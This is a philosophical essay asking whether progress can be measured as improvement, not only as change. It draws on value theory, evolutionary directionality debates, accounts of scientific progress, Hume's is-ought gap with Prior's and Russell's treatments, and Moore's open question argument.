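# Can progress be measured as improvement, and not only as change or capability?

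## What are we claiming when we call a change progress?

Progress most commonly means change for the better. People apply the word to societies, sciences, technologies, pupils and patients, and they usually support it with figures, such as a rise in literacy, a fall in infant deaths, or a drop in the fuel an engine burns for the same work. These figures record a change, but calling the change an improvement is a further claim, and philosophers disagree about what could establish it.

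The disagreement involves two kinds of claim. A descriptive claim is about how things are, not whether that is good or bad, such as "the river is two degrees warmer than it was in 1990." An evaluative claim is that something is good, bad, better or worse, such as "the river is in a worse state than it was in 1990." Anyone who makes an evaluative claim relies on a standard, which is whatever they judge the thing by. An angler who wants carp and an angler who wants trout can agree that the river has warmed but disagree about whether it is worse, because they judge it by different standards.

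### Direction and improvement

Calling a change progress usually both describes it and judges it to be an improvement. *On Progress* (Wilkinson 2025), an Oxford thesis in political theory, adopts a definition by Alain de Benoist, a writer of the French New Right, that has a descriptive element (things change in a given direction) and an evaluative, or "axiological", element (the change is an improvement). The biologist Francisco Ayala divided the idea of evolutionary progress into much the same two parts: directional change, meaning a sustained rise or fall in some property, and a judgement that the later state is better by some standard. A graph can show the directional change, but it does not supply the standard for judging the later state better.

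People sometimes use the word "progress" without judging the change to be good. Jason Crawford, in The Roots of Progress' *What is progress?*, gives the basic meaning as advancement along a path, or to a state that is more advanced by some standard, and points out that doctors speak of the progress of a disease in this sense. Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, adds the example of climate change. She notices that people tend to imply approval when they speak of progress *in* an area, but not when they say that a particular process is progressing. For example, "there has been progress in cancer treatment" implies approval, while "the cancer has progressed" does not.

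Albersmeier distinguishes five concepts of progress, and only one of them, amelioration, means change for the better. "Genetic" progress is just a succession of events. Teleological progress is movement towards a goal fixed in advance, as when an organism matures. Open-ended progress follows a regular principle but has no fixed destination; her example is biological evolution. Transformative progress is a variety of open-ended progress in which people revise their own goals along the way. Her list is a reply to the philosopher Ruth Macklin, who held in 1977 that every judgement of progress expresses a favourable attitude. Albersmeier seems right about usage, since we also say that diseases progress. For measurement, though, it matters little who is right about the word, because on either account a speaker who means "improvement" needs grounds for claiming improvement as well as change.

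The two uses are harder to separate than the disease example suggests. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2016), in *On Locating Value in Making Moral Progress*, describes passing a building site and noticing that the builders had finished the first floor. He could naturally have said that they had made progress, even if he saw nothing valuable in the building. He suggests that the speaker may mean that the change has brought closer a goal that *someone* values, so that it is progress from the builders' point of view. Or the speaker may believe that the change is valuable if the goal is. The same holds for moral progress. An observer with no objection to drink could still say that a temperance society's members have made moral progress since they joined.

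Rønnow-Rasmussen calls these readings only "quasi" descriptive because both depend on the idea of value, since either somebody has to think the goal good or the condition has to mention its being good. In the fully evaluative reading, which he takes to be the usual one, a person who says that Anna has made moral progress is committed to the view that she changed for the better. Anna need not be a better person overall, though, because she may have gained in one respect and declined in others. She may also have made more progress than Bernard and still be the worse of the two, because she may have started lower.

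Rønnow-Rasmussen also finds "making progress" ambiguous. Suppose someone secretly alters Geert's brain, and Geert then sincerely gives up his racist views. If making progress requires taking an active part in the change, Geert has made none. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks that Geert has still made progress in a weaker sense, and that the world has too. Tools and institutions can make progress in this weaker sense without being agents.

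In its improvement sense, "progress" expresses what philosophers call a thick concept, one that seems to describe and evaluate at once. Cruelty and health are other examples. Someone who hears that a prison guard was cruel learns something about what the guard did and also that the speaker condemns it. Thin concepts, such as good, bad and better, evaluate a thing and convey almost nothing else about it. Many words used to report measurements, such as "poverty" and "error", are arguably thick as well. Philosophers dispute whether a thick concept can be split into a descriptive part and a separate evaluation.

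### A translation program with half the errors

Suppose that a program for translating Portuguese into English made 12 errors per 1,000 words last year and makes 6 now. Its makers announce progress. They could be making any of four claims:

- The program's error rate fell.
- The program is a better translator.
- Its users are better off.
- The world is better for it.

The claim about the error rate is descriptive once the makers have fixed a rule for what counts as an error. The rule reflects somebody's view of what a translation should do, but people who reject that view can still apply the rule and reach the same count. The comparison also needs similar texts in both years, because switching from poems to weather bulletins could halve the count even if the program stayed the same.

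We can conclude that the program is a better translator only if errors counted in this way matter to the quality of a translation, and nothing else that matters has got worse by enough to cancel the gain. Either assumption could be false. Last year's twelve errors may have been missing articles and misplaced commas, while one of this year's six may turn "do not take with alcohol" into its opposite. The program may also have begun to skip difficult sentences, which lowers the count if the rule covers only the sentences it translates.

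Whether a better translation program leaves its users better off depends on what they do with the translations. Imagine a clinic that uses the program for patient leaflets. Last year the program made 12 errors per 1,000 words, and an employee who checked each leaflet caught 10 of them, so 2 reached the patients. The program now makes 6 errors per 1,000 words, but the clinic hears that it has improved and drops the check, so all 6 reach the patients. Even if we grant that the program is a better translator, the patients have worse leaflets. Users can also gain when the program translates no better than before, for example if its makers only cut the price.

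To claim that the world is better, the makers need premises about everyone else. Relatives who share no language can write to each other, but some human translators lose work and some swindlers send more convincing letters. Somebody has to decide whose gains and losses count, and how much. The makers must also assume that the world itself can be better or worse, which some philosophers deny.

### Good of its kind, good for someone, good overall

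"Better" means something different in the claims about the program, its users and the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) distinguishes the corresponding uses of "good" with the sentences "that is a good knife", "it is good for him to talk to her" and "it is good that you came".

A good knife is good of its kind, meaning that it meets the standard that goes with being a knife. Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) gives the classic account, which compares "red car" with "good car". If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they can establish that it is a red car. Nobody can establish that something is a good car by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car. "Good" behaves like "big" in "big flea", since a big flea is not a big animal. The noun helps to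 fix the standard. Geach concluded that calling a thing good of its kind describes it and need not recommend it. For example, someone can call a man a good burglar without commending him. Similarly, someone who wishes that the translation program did not exist could agree that it has become a better translator.

Hansson (2002), in *The dual nature of technological concepts*, applies this kind of analysis to artefacts. He sorts value statements by whether the speaker leaves the standard open ("her decision was very good"), names a point of view ("morally good") or names a category ("a good pen"). He proposes that words for artefacts always come with criteria of inclusion, which determine whether a thing is a pen at all, and criteria of quality, which determine how good a pen it is. A leaking pen is still a pen, but a bad one. For tools, the criteria of quality cover what the thing does in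 competent hands and the absence of unintended effects. They don't include price, which is why people say that a hammer is good but too expensive.

Hansson also remarks that the list of criteria is probably never complete. Hardly anyone would list "does not leak toxic substances" as a criterion for a good camera until they came across a camera that leaked. This makes quality hard to measure, because a scoring rule covers only the criteria its writers thought of.

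Whether something is good for someone depends on facts about that person. In *Goodness and Advice*, Thomson (1999) says that hot lemonade is very likely good for a man with a sore throat but may be bad for him if he also has an ulcer. The same event can also be good for one person and bad for another, as a football result is for the two teams' supporters.

The remaining use, good overall or "good simpliciter", is contested. Thomson holds that there is no such property, because all goodness is goodness in a way. She asks whether anyone can make sense of the question "Was St Francis better than chocolate?" Geach thought the word "event" was too empty to supply a standard. He wrote that Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but that it is senseless to ask whether it was simply a good or bad event. If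 they are right, "the world is better for it" is an incomplete claim until the speaker adds for whom, or in what way.

Others think the sentence makes sense. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that "it is good that this happened" can be short for "this is a good state of affairs", and that philosophers then have to argue about which states of affairs are good, if any are. Another proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey is that overall goodness is the sum of what is good for each person, though its defenders still have to explain how to do the adding. Abma's *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter* surveys a continuing debate over which of the two kinds of value exists, or whether both do. A person who claims overall improvement can therefore expect to be challenged on whether there is such a thing as overall goodness, as well as on the facts.

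### Capabilities and outcomes

Things also differ in why they are worth having. Something has instrumental value if it is good for what it leads to, and final value if it is good for its own sake. (Many philosophers call final value "intrinsic", though some reserve that word for value that a thing has through its own inner nature, whatever its relations to other things.) A patient wants an accurate leaflet in order to take the right dose, and wants the right dose in order to get well. The usual argument is that such a chain has to end in something with final value. More of an instrumental good is an improvement only to the extent that it leads to things with final value.

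Crawford bases his account of human progress on a similar contrast. He calls scientific, technological and economic advances material progress. Together with better social organisation, they make up progress in capabilities, which is growth in people's ability to do whatever they decide to do. He does not regard this as an end in itself. "True" progress, for him, is progress in outcomes, meaning advancement towards what is ultimately valuable, and identifying what is valuable requires a theory of value. Crawford takes a humanist view, in which the outcome that counts is human well-being. He includes in it health, happiness and life satisfaction, as well as knowledge, beauty, love, adventure and purpose.

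Crawford acknowledges that other people use other standards. The biologist David Graber valued wild nature for its own sake, above human happiness, and by that standard almost everything people do is the opposite of progress. Crawford also cites a Lutheran who judged a society mainly by the share of its people who are baptised and regularly go to church. All three could accept the same statistics on steel, vaccines and schooling and still disagree about whether the last two centuries brought progress.

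Crawford can speak of progress without qualification because he starts from the premise that gains in capability lead, on the whole, to gains in outcomes, though he does not claim that the two move in step. The Enlightenment philosopher Condorcet believed something stronger, that prosperity would naturally make people humane and just, but Crawford thinks the world wars and totalitarian states of the twentieth century refuted him. Crawford grants that technology within an evil social system can do more harm than good. At the other extreme, Rousseau held that advances in the sciences and the arts had added nothing to true happiness and had corrupted people's souls.

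The premise is partly causal, so historical evidence bears on it. It also depends on which outcomes one counts, since evidence that would support it for life expectancy does not support it for wild rivers. Single cases do little to test it because it concerns the overall effect. In the clinic with the unchecked leaflets, capability rose and outcomes got worse, but Crawford could accept any number of such cases as long as larger gains elsewhere outweighed them. To show that they do, he would have to add up gains and losses of very different kinds.

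Crawford reserves the unqualified word "progress" for change that is good overall. He observes that a person can acknowledge growth and still oppose it, but cannot do the same with progress. Critics of industrial society instead put the word in quotation marks and deny that progress has taken place. On this usage, progress is good by definition, and the dispute is over whether a given rise in production or knowledge counts as progress.

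Crawford sums up the historical inquiry as asking whether, given a standard of value, things are getting better. To answer that from a set of figures, we first have to settle three other questions. The first is whether facts can establish that a change is an improvement, or whether the standard always has to come from somewhere else. The second is whether anyone can measure improvement itself, rather than quantities that often rise with it. The third is whether anyone can rank a later state above or below an earlier one when the change brings gains in some respects and losses in others.

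## Can a science measure progress by direction alone?

A scientist could avoid disputes about value by reporting only the direction of a change, not whether it is an improvement. Biologists, for example, can measure a trend in brain size without agreeing on whether large brains are good. They have argued for decades over whether to treat evolution this way, and philosophers of science have had a similar argument about science itself.

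### Replacing progress with directionality

Ayala defined progress as directional change combined with improvement, and he thought evolution had brought progress by some standards and not by others. In a summary of his views, CARTA's *Human Evolution and Progress*, he points out that organisms can advance in some attributes and go backwards in others. Bacteria, for instance, make all their own components, while human beings depend on other organisms. He considered the ability to obtain and process information about the environment an especially meaningful standard, and humans rank highest by it. The geneticists Moya and Latorre (2024), in *Francisco J. Ayala*, describe his account as evaluative but not unscientific, because the attributes are objective properties that biologists could measure.

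Which organisms count as most advanced depends on the standard a biologist picks. Caruana (2002), in *Science and Progress*, observes that bacteria rank above humans by self-sufficiency. They may also rank high by total mass, since some researchers think that underground bacteria could weigh about as much as all the life on the surface. Caruana concludes only that bacteria are better than humans in some respects. Anyone who wants to put humans at the top has to defend the standard first. He also objects to the proposal that evolution progresses when the total mass of living things grows, because human overpopulation would then count as progress.

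In a 1988 paper, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called progress a "noxious, culturally embedded, untestable, nonoperational, intractable idea" and proposed that biologists replace it with an operational notion of directionality, meaning one that researchers can measure. For example, a biologist might count the types of cell in a series of animals and report whether the number rose, without judging whether having more types is better.

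Beliefnet's *the accidental creationist* (2002), an article by one of Gould's critics, reports that by the time of his book *Full House* (1996) Gould accepted that the most complex species may tend to become more complex, and that average complexity may have risen. He still denied that this was progress, because he thought the growth was random. Randomness is a good objection to the claim that evolution has a built-in tendency to produce higher forms of life, but it doesn't show that the outcome is no improvement. Lottery winners, for example, are better off by chance. A steady trend also need not be an improvement, as when a tumour grows.

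Richard Dawkins reviewed Gould's *Full House* in *Human chauvinism* (1997) and complained that Gould had attacked a definition of progress chosen to put humans on top. Dawkins preferred to define progress as the tendency of a lineage to become better fitted to its own way of life by accumulating features that work together as adaptations. A line of eagles progresses in this sense as its eyesight sharpens, and a line of tapeworms can progress too, although neither becomes more like us. Dawkins still treats progress as improvement, which he judges by how well an organism is equipped to survive and reproduce in the way its kind does. He thinks natural selection gives biologists a reason to use this standard.

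McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, considers the related idea that evolution has its own standard of success, just as the rules of tennis determine who wins. He replies that even in tennis we can call players successful for their sportsmanship or their influence on the game. He imagines a species that spreads by using up its resources and destroying its competitors. Selection favours it, but many people would feel uneasy calling it a success, and McShea thinks this is because they are applying their own values. He is willing to say that nature "values" whatever evolution promotes, as long as the word is understood as a metaphor. Success in this sense could be a disaster judged by what humans care about, and he argues that no evidence could show which standard is right.

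### Driven and passive trends

Measuring direction is hard because the same rising line can have different causes. McShea distinguishes a trend, which is a net change in some variable, from a tendency, which is a force that may or may not produce a trend. A graph of share prices over 90 years shows a trend, but prices could in principle have risen by chance. Conversely, a man who leans against his house gives it a tendency to slide away from him, but the house doesn't move.

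Biologists call a trend driven if some tendency pushes lineages in that direction, and passive if it arises without one. Gould thought the growth of complexity was passive. Life began close to the least complexity a living thing can have, a limit he called the left wall. Lineages could not become much simpler than that, so any noticeable change in complexity had to be an increase.

We can see how this works by following 16 imaginary lineages that all start at complexity 1, the minimum. In each round, every lineage has an equal chance of moving up one step or down one step, except that a lineage at 1 stays there instead of moving down. After four rounds the expected result is:

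| Complexity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lineages | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The highest complexity has risen from 1 to 5 and the average from 1 to about 2.2, although nothing favoured complexity. The most common value is still 1. Gould made the same point about life on Earth, where bacteria remain the most abundant organisms.

McShea warns especially against reading much into a rising maximum. As the number of groups grows, we should expect the most extreme group to become more extreme anyway, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. To find out whether something is driving a trend, researchers compare it with what a random process would produce. For example, they can look at lineages well above the minimum, which have room to move both ways. If descendants there are more complex than their ancestors much more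 often than they are simpler, a passive spread is a poor explanation. Gould believed that the fossils showed no such bias. Kirkus Reviews summarised him as finding that descendants could just as easily become simpler.

Even a driven trend can arise without natural selection. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue that the parts of organisms tend to become more different from one another without selection, because accidents accumulate. The direction of a trend also depends on the group and feature studied. The maximum number of cell types has risen over the history of animals, while the number of skull bones has fallen in part of the history of vertebrates, and a biologist could use either as a measure of complexity.

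### Complexity in genomes

Moya and Latorre try to turn Ayala's ideas into a research programme. They consider three things that might increase as organisms improve: efficiency in surviving and reproducing, abundance, and complexity. Efficiency is hard to compare across millions of years because it depends on the environment, and counting organisms over such periods is hard too. Complexity is hard to measure because biologists have no agreed way to divide an organism into its many parts and functions.

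Moya and Latorre therefore propose to measure the complexity of genomes, which they think can be defined precisely, measured in practice, and applied to every organism. Researchers can measure how far a computer can compress a genome, or how its short sequences are distributed, and compare the result with that for a random genome of the same length. The amount of DNA alone is not enough because, as Caruana notes, genome size does not track the complexity of the organism, and much DNA is repetitive.

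Moya and Latorre also take from Ayala a distinction between uniform progress, in which the measure rises at every stage, and net progress, in which it may fall for a time but ends higher than it began. They argue that claims of either kind need statistical tests, which Ayala did not spell out. In a 2020 study of cyanobacteria, a very old group of bacteria, they and their colleagues found that more recent lineages scored higher on some of the measures, and that the pattern looked driven rather than passive. They say it is still an open question whether the same holds for life as a whole.

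If further studies found a driven trend towards genome complexity across the whole tree of life, that would be strong evidence against Gould's account of the cause. But it would not show that complex genomes are better than simple ones, because the tests compare scores without testing whether a higher score is an improvement. Moya and Latorre follow Ayala in adding that "better" need not mean morally good. That is fair, but they still need a reason to count greater complexity as an improvement.

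Moya and Latorre have studied bacteria that live inside the cells of insects and other hosts. These bacteria have lost much of their genomes and can no longer live independently. They have regressed in complexity, but by Dawkins's standard they may have progressed, if losing unused genes makes them better fitted to life inside a host. Moya and Latorre add that host and bacteria together may form a new and more complex entity, so whether complexity has fallen depends on which organism we measure. Someone could accept all these measurements and still deny that the bacteria have got worse.

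### Whether organisms supply a standard

Some philosophers think that biology contains a standard of improvement. In *Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory*, De Cesare (2026) argues that there are "organic" values, which make it meaningful to say that living things have improved. She applies the idea mainly to adaptation on a local scale. More tentatively, she suggests that evolvability, roughly the capacity to go on evolving, could be a standard of progress for life as a whole.

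Everyday judgments give some support to the idea that things can be good or bad for an organism itself. Water is good for a cactus whether or not anybody likes cacti, and a heart that pumps weakly is a bad heart. If a plant has interests in this thin sense, then roots that reach water more reliably are an improvement *for the plant*, and a botanist can discover this without knowing what people prefer. The idea that organisms have interests fits the distinction between what is good for someone and what is good overall. It also explains why biologists find it hard to describe adaptation without words such as "better".

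Adaptation is relative to an environment, so a thicker coat that is an improvement in an ice age may become a burden when the climate warms. A series of such improvements need not add up to any lasting gain. Selection also favours reproduction, which can conflict with an organism's survival. Pacific salmon die after spawning, and it isn't obvious that the adaptations behind this are good for the individual salmon. What is good for a parasite is often bad for its host. McShea adds that even if nature did have values, we would have no obligation to share them. A defender of organic values can accept all this and still maintain that an adaptation is an improvement for the organism that has it, but she would need a further argument to say that the living world as a whole has improved.

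### Accounts of scientific progress

Science also has measures of pure direction. Papers and citations are easy to count, and both have risen enormously. Bakshi, in *on scientific progress*, reports that the most cited scientific paper, which describes a way of measuring the protein in a solution, had 234,261 citations by January 2025. That is around 85 times as many as Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, but Bakshi does not infer that the protein paper was 85 times as influential. A deeper problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress*, is that citations show that a paper has moved other scientists but not that it has moved them in the right direction. To judge that, we have to know what the paper claims and what scientists already knew when it appeared.

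Some philosophers, known as naturalists, hoped to replace questions about what science *should* achieve with historical studies of what scientists do. Larry Laudan, for example, proposed restating philosophical models of scientific change as claims about how science works and testing them against its history. The Encyclopedia replies that scientists of the same period often disagree about what good science is, and that a definition of progress should help us judge their choices. Defining progress as whatever direction science takes would rule out the possibility of science going wrong.

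Dellsén (2021), in *Understanding scientific progress*, calls scientific progress a thick concept because it implies improvement as well as change. So scientists have some reason to pursue a research project if completing it would count as progress. Dellsén therefore thinks we should test accounts of progress against our considered judgements about which research is worth doing, rather than against how people use the phrase "scientific progress".

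He limits the question to cognitive improvement, meaning improvement in theories and other representations of the world, so better funding does not count. He also separates changes that constitute progress, which are improvements whatever happens next, from changes that only promote it by making later improvements more likely. Philosophers have four main proposals about what constitutes progress:

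- **Truthlikeness.** Science progresses when its theories come closer to the truth. Karl Popper introduced this idea and Ilkka Niiniluoto has developed it.
- **Knowledge.** Science progresses when scientists accumulate knowledge, as Alexander Bird holds. A true belief that is only a lucky guess is not knowledge.
- **Understanding.** Science progresses when its published results enable people to understand more. This is Dellsén's view.
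- **Problem-solving.** Science progresses when its theories solve more problems. Thomas Kuhn and Laudan defended versions of this.

Dellsén uses "understanding" to mean grasping an accurate and comprehensive model of what a thing depends on. His example is an object of mass *m* attached to a spring of stiffness *k*. If someone pulls the object a distance *x* from its resting position and lets go, its acceleration is *a* = −*kx*/*m*, ignoring friction. Someone who grasps this knows that the acceleration depends on the object's mass and not on its volume. Adding friction to the model makes it more accurate and so increases understanding.

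An imagined case shows how the accounts differ. A fever returns to a town every summer, and the doctors blame bad air. One year a clerk miscopies the register of deaths, so that it looks as if all the victims drank from the same two wells. The doctors conclude that the fever spreads through water. They happen to be right, but the correct register would have given them no reason to think so. Three years later they collect proper evidence, and it confirms what they already believe.

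If progress means increasing truthlikeness, the doctors made progress in the year of the clerk's mistake, because their theory came closer to the truth. They also made progress that year if progress means increasing understanding, since Dellsén does not require good evidence for the better model. But if progress means accumulating knowledge, they were only lucky that year, and they learned what causes the fever only when they got the evidence. On the other two views, the new evidence made little difference to progress on that question, because their theory stayed the same.

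On the problem-solving account, whether the true theory was progress depends on which problems the doctors cared about. If the bad-air theory had already explained to their satisfaction why the fever comes in summer and strikes near the river, the true theory might solve no more of their problems than the false one did. Learning more truths also doesn't always increase understanding. If the doctors had recorded the exact minute of every death, they would have understood the fever no better unless the times revealed something about its causes.

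A historian could agree with all of this about what the doctors believed and when, and still not know in which year they made progress. That depends on which account of progress the historian chooses, and the choice is partly a judgement about what makes research valuable.

Bakshi argues that all accounts based on truth, knowledge or understanding overlook methods and tools. The makers of the superconducting magnets for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, used a technique that physicists had worked out long before. Bakshi claims that building the magnets created no new knowledge but was clearly scientific progress, since physicists could not have detected the Higgs boson in 2012 without them. One could reply, using Dellsén's distinction, that the magnets promoted progress without constituting it. Bakshi rejects the distinction and proposes to judge a development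 by how far it takes science from its present state, without reference to a final goal. We would still need to tell good departures from bad ones, because scientists could also leave their present state by forgetting half of what they know.

### The dispute over the aims of science

Many philosophers have tried to derive the standard of scientific progress from the aim of science. If science aims at knowledge, they reason, then it progresses by accumulating knowledge. The standard would then be something like a fact about science, which we could discover by studying it. In a 2023 book, Darrell Rowbottom argued that individual scientists have aims, such as winning prizes or earning more, but that it makes no good sense to attribute an aim to science itself. He also denied that there are objective standards of progress, and recommended that we usually avoid the word "progress" and speak instead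 of the standards that people impose. Gould's advice was nearly the opposite, since he wanted to leave standards out.

Dellsén (2025), in *Scientific Progress*, agrees that science probably has no aim but denies that this matters. Sharpening a knife improves it, though knives have no aims. He also imagines a friend who is trying to ruin his own health. If you hide his cigarettes and get him to take walks, his health makes progress, even though this defeats his purpose. People can also speak of a group's progress towards an aim they don't share, as with the temperance society. Dellsén calls this internal-aim progress and thinks it is the wrong thing to study, because the point of the debate is to find out which research deserves the large sums governments spend on science.

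Dellsén's most striking case is a science that aims to subject most of humanity to a supposedly superior group, and that publishes fraudulent papers to bring this about. It would make progress by achieving its aim, but nobody should want to fund such progress. Someone might reply that this would no longer be science. Dellsén answers that the reply concedes most of his point, because we would then have to decide which aims are properly scientific before we could learn anything from an institution's aims.

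Dellsén also disputes Rowbottom's conclusion about objectivity. He argues that objective standards of progress may be puzzling, but no more so than objective standards of anything else, so anyone who doubts them should doubt all evaluative claims equally. He thinks such standards may even help explain what scientists do. For example, journals retract papers with fabricated data, and a natural explanation is that it is better if other researchers are not misled. Opponents can explain retractions just as well by saying that scientists *believe* this is better, and Dellsén admits that his explanation will not convince people who already reject objective values.

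Others still defend aims. Niiniluoto replied to Rowbottom in 2025 that science as an institution does have an aim, and Jacob Stegenga argued in 2026 that science aims at common knowledge. Choi (2026), in *Progress in Science*, looks for a compromise. Choi thinks that aims explain why progress has an opposite. If a baker wants a cake, melting the chocolate is progress and scrambling the eggs is regress. But university departments, drug companies and weapons laboratories have such different aims that no single one could define science. Choi therefore defines progress in science as achieving, or getting closer to, good aims that people have within it.

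Choi includes the word "good" in this definition because some aims are trivial or harmful, and says that philosophers should now ask which aims are good. Although Choi and Dellsén disagree about aims, neither believes that a survey of what scientists are trying to do could establish whether they have made progress. They differ more over accidental discoveries. If a chemist finds a cure that nobody was looking for, Choi has to identify an aim that the discovery serves before counting it as progress, but Dellsén does not.

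### The price of leaving value out

When a field measures only direction, people with opposed values can check the same result. The finding about cyanobacteria would hold even for someone who thinks simple genomes are better. Researchers can also investigate the causes of a trend without first settling what is good.

Biologists who measure only direction still have to choose what to measure. McShea lists well over a dozen variables that biologists have expected to rise over the history of life, including body size, intelligence, diversity and entropy. Researchers have documented a trend numerically for all of life in only three: body size, the rate at which organisms use energy relative to their mass, and the number of levels of parts within wholes. Without a standard, biologists cannot decide how much weight to give each variable, so they can report that a lineage has gone up on one and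 down on another, but not how it has done overall.

People can also easily bring values back in without noticing. McShea describes how someone might count population growth as evidence of human success, then count effective population control as further evidence, having switched from what evolution promotes to what people want. He has also seen biologists define complexity as the number of levels in an organism, then claim that humans have reached a new level because they have language. In both cases the measurements may be good, but the conclusion relies on an unstated standard.

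For some purposes, measuring direction alone loses little. A palaeontologist who wants to know why skulls came to have fewer bones does not need to decide whether fewer is better. But a government dividing its research budget has to decide which projects are worth paying for. It cannot work that out from a rising number of papers, or from a closer study of why the number is rising.

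## Can facts alone show that things have got better?

A government that wants to fund the most worthwhile research needs a standard for what counts as worthwhile, as well as figures. Many philosophers think more figures can't supply that standard, and they usually trace the reason to a paragraph in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40).

### Hume's gap

Hume noticed that writers on morality begin with statements about what *is* the case and then suddenly switch to what *ought* to be. He thought "ought" expressed a new relation, and that these writers had to explain how they could deduce it from statements of a quite different kind.

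Philosophers today usually read this as a claim about valid inference. An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever all its premises are true. What they call Hume's Law is the claim that no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what ought to be. Conclusions about what is better raise the same problem. For example:

- Fewer children die than fifty years ago.
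- So things are better than fifty years ago.

The argument "fewer children die, so things are better" is not valid, because someone could accept the premise and deny the conclusion without contradiction. It needs two more premises. The first is that a fall in child deaths makes things better unless losses elsewhere outweigh it, and the second is that no losses do. People rarely state the first because almost everyone accepts it, but it is still an evaluative claim. The need for such a premise is easier to see in "fewer people marry before they are twenty-five, so things are better", because readers disagree about whether that change is an improvement.

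Hume also made a stronger claim about what moral qualities are. If you examine a wilful murder from every side, he wrote, you will find passions, motives and thoughts, but "the vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object." You find it only when you look into yourself and notice a feeling of disapproval. He compared vice and virtue to colours and sounds, which the science of his day treated as perceptions in the mind. A reader can accept his point about inference and still reject this account of vice.

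### Prior's counterexample

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior argued that Hume's Law is false as it stands. Charles Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book by the logician Gillian Russell, gives a simplified version of his case. It uses two arguments. One has a single premise:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- So tea-drinking is common in England, or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

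This is valid because "P or Q" is true whenever P is true. The other has two premises:

- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Tea-drinking is common in England, or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- So every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This is valid too, since ruling out one of two alternatives leaves the other. Hume's Law fails whether or not the "or" sentence is itself a moral statement. If it is, the single-premise argument reaches a moral conclusion from a plain fact. If it isn't, the two-premise argument has only non-moral premises, and its conclusion is certainly moral.

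Prior's trick would not help demonstrate progress. From "fewer children die" we can validly infer "fewer children die, or the world is better". But the fall in deaths makes that sentence true whether or not the world is better. To infer "the world is better" from it, we would need the premise that "fewer children die" is false, which contradicts the fact we started from.

Logicians have tried to restate Hume's Law so that cases like Prior's no longer refute it. In 1989, Pigden proposed checking whether an argument stays valid when we replace the moral part of its conclusion with anything we like. The single-premise argument stays valid if it ends "or every New Zealander is a hedgehog", so its validity doesn't depend on the part about shooting. Pigden's proposal requires him to deny that "ought" is a logical word like "not" or "all", though some logicians treat it as one.

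Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, instead defines normative sentences by what could change them from true to false. She uses a standard way of modelling "ought". Each model contains a set of possible worlds, or ways things could be. One is the actual world, and some count as "superb". "It ought to be that *p*" is true if *p* holds in every superb world. She counts a sentence as normative if, in some model, changing only which worlds are superb can turn it from true to false.

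Suppose the only possible worlds are ours, where few children die, and another, where many do. In our world, "Few children die" is true whichever world is superb. "It ought to be that few children die" is true if only our world is superb, but false if only the other one is. So the first sentence is descriptive and the second is normative.

Russell then proves that descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion, with one exception. The exception is the case in which the truth of the premises guarantees that the conclusion stays true however we change the set of superb worlds. The proof takes three steps:

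- Suppose the exception does not apply. Then there is a model in which the premises are true, and some change in its superb worlds gives a model in which the conclusion is false.
- The premises are descriptive, so the change leaves them true.
- The changed model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

Prior's single-premise argument falls under the exception because, if tea-drinking is common in England, no change of norms can make the "or" sentence false. In his two-premise argument, the premises taken together are already normative, because their truth depends on which worlds are superb.

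The exception also covers cases that are harder to dismiss as tricks. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, "the doctors could not have saved the child" entails "it is not the case that the doctors ought to have saved the child". George Mavrodes raised this kind of counterexample in 1964. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, made a similar objection to an earlier version of the theorem, arguing that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". Russell now accepts such inferences. If the child survives in no possible world, the child survives in no superb world either, whichever worlds we call superb.

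No counterexample could refute a law with this exception, because by the reasoning in the proof, any valid argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion falls under it. The theorem still gives us a useful test: facts entail an evaluative conclusion only if the conclusion would hold on *any* norms. Russell proves a general version that lets us vary things other than the set of superb worlds, so we can apply the test to "better" by varying a ranking of worlds. If we replace our ranking with that of a misanthrope who prefers more children to die, the number of deaths stays the same but "things are better" becomes false. A fall in child deaths therefore doesn't by itself entail that things have got better.

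Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* reports that many philosophers think Hume's Law supports the view that moral judgements are not really true or false. Pigden rejects this inference. Russell's methods also show that nobody can deduce substantive claims about the future from claims about the past, yet nobody concludes that claims about the future have no truth-value. People regularly form reasonable beliefs about the future from past evidence without deducing them. So even if Hume's Law is true, there can be facts about improvement, and other facts can be evidence for them.

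### The open question argument

Facts alone could show that things have got better if the missing premise were true by definition. We can infer "he is unmarried" from "he is a bachelor" because of what "bachelor" means. If "better" meant "containing more pleasure", anyone who could measure pleasure could measure improvement.

G. E. Moore attacked definitions of this kind in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If we know that an experience is pleasant, we can still ask whether it is good, and a person could understand the question without knowing the answer. Moore's followers call such a question open. "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" is not open, because anyone who understands it knows the answer. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasant experience was good would be just as pointless. Moore thought that every other definition of "good" in terms of natural properties would fail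 in the same way. He concluded that goodness is a simple property, distinct from all the properties that the natural sciences study. According to *Moral Non-Naturalism* (Ridge 2025), philosophers disagree about how to define non-naturalism but widely agree that Moore's view is a clear case of it.

Foot's *Moral Arguments* (1958) repeated an older complaint that Moore's case was always in danger of becoming a truism. Moore found it hard to explain what a natural property is. If it is just any property other than goodness, then of course goodness is not one. A correct definition can also be surprising, so a question may seem open only because people have not thought about it long enough.

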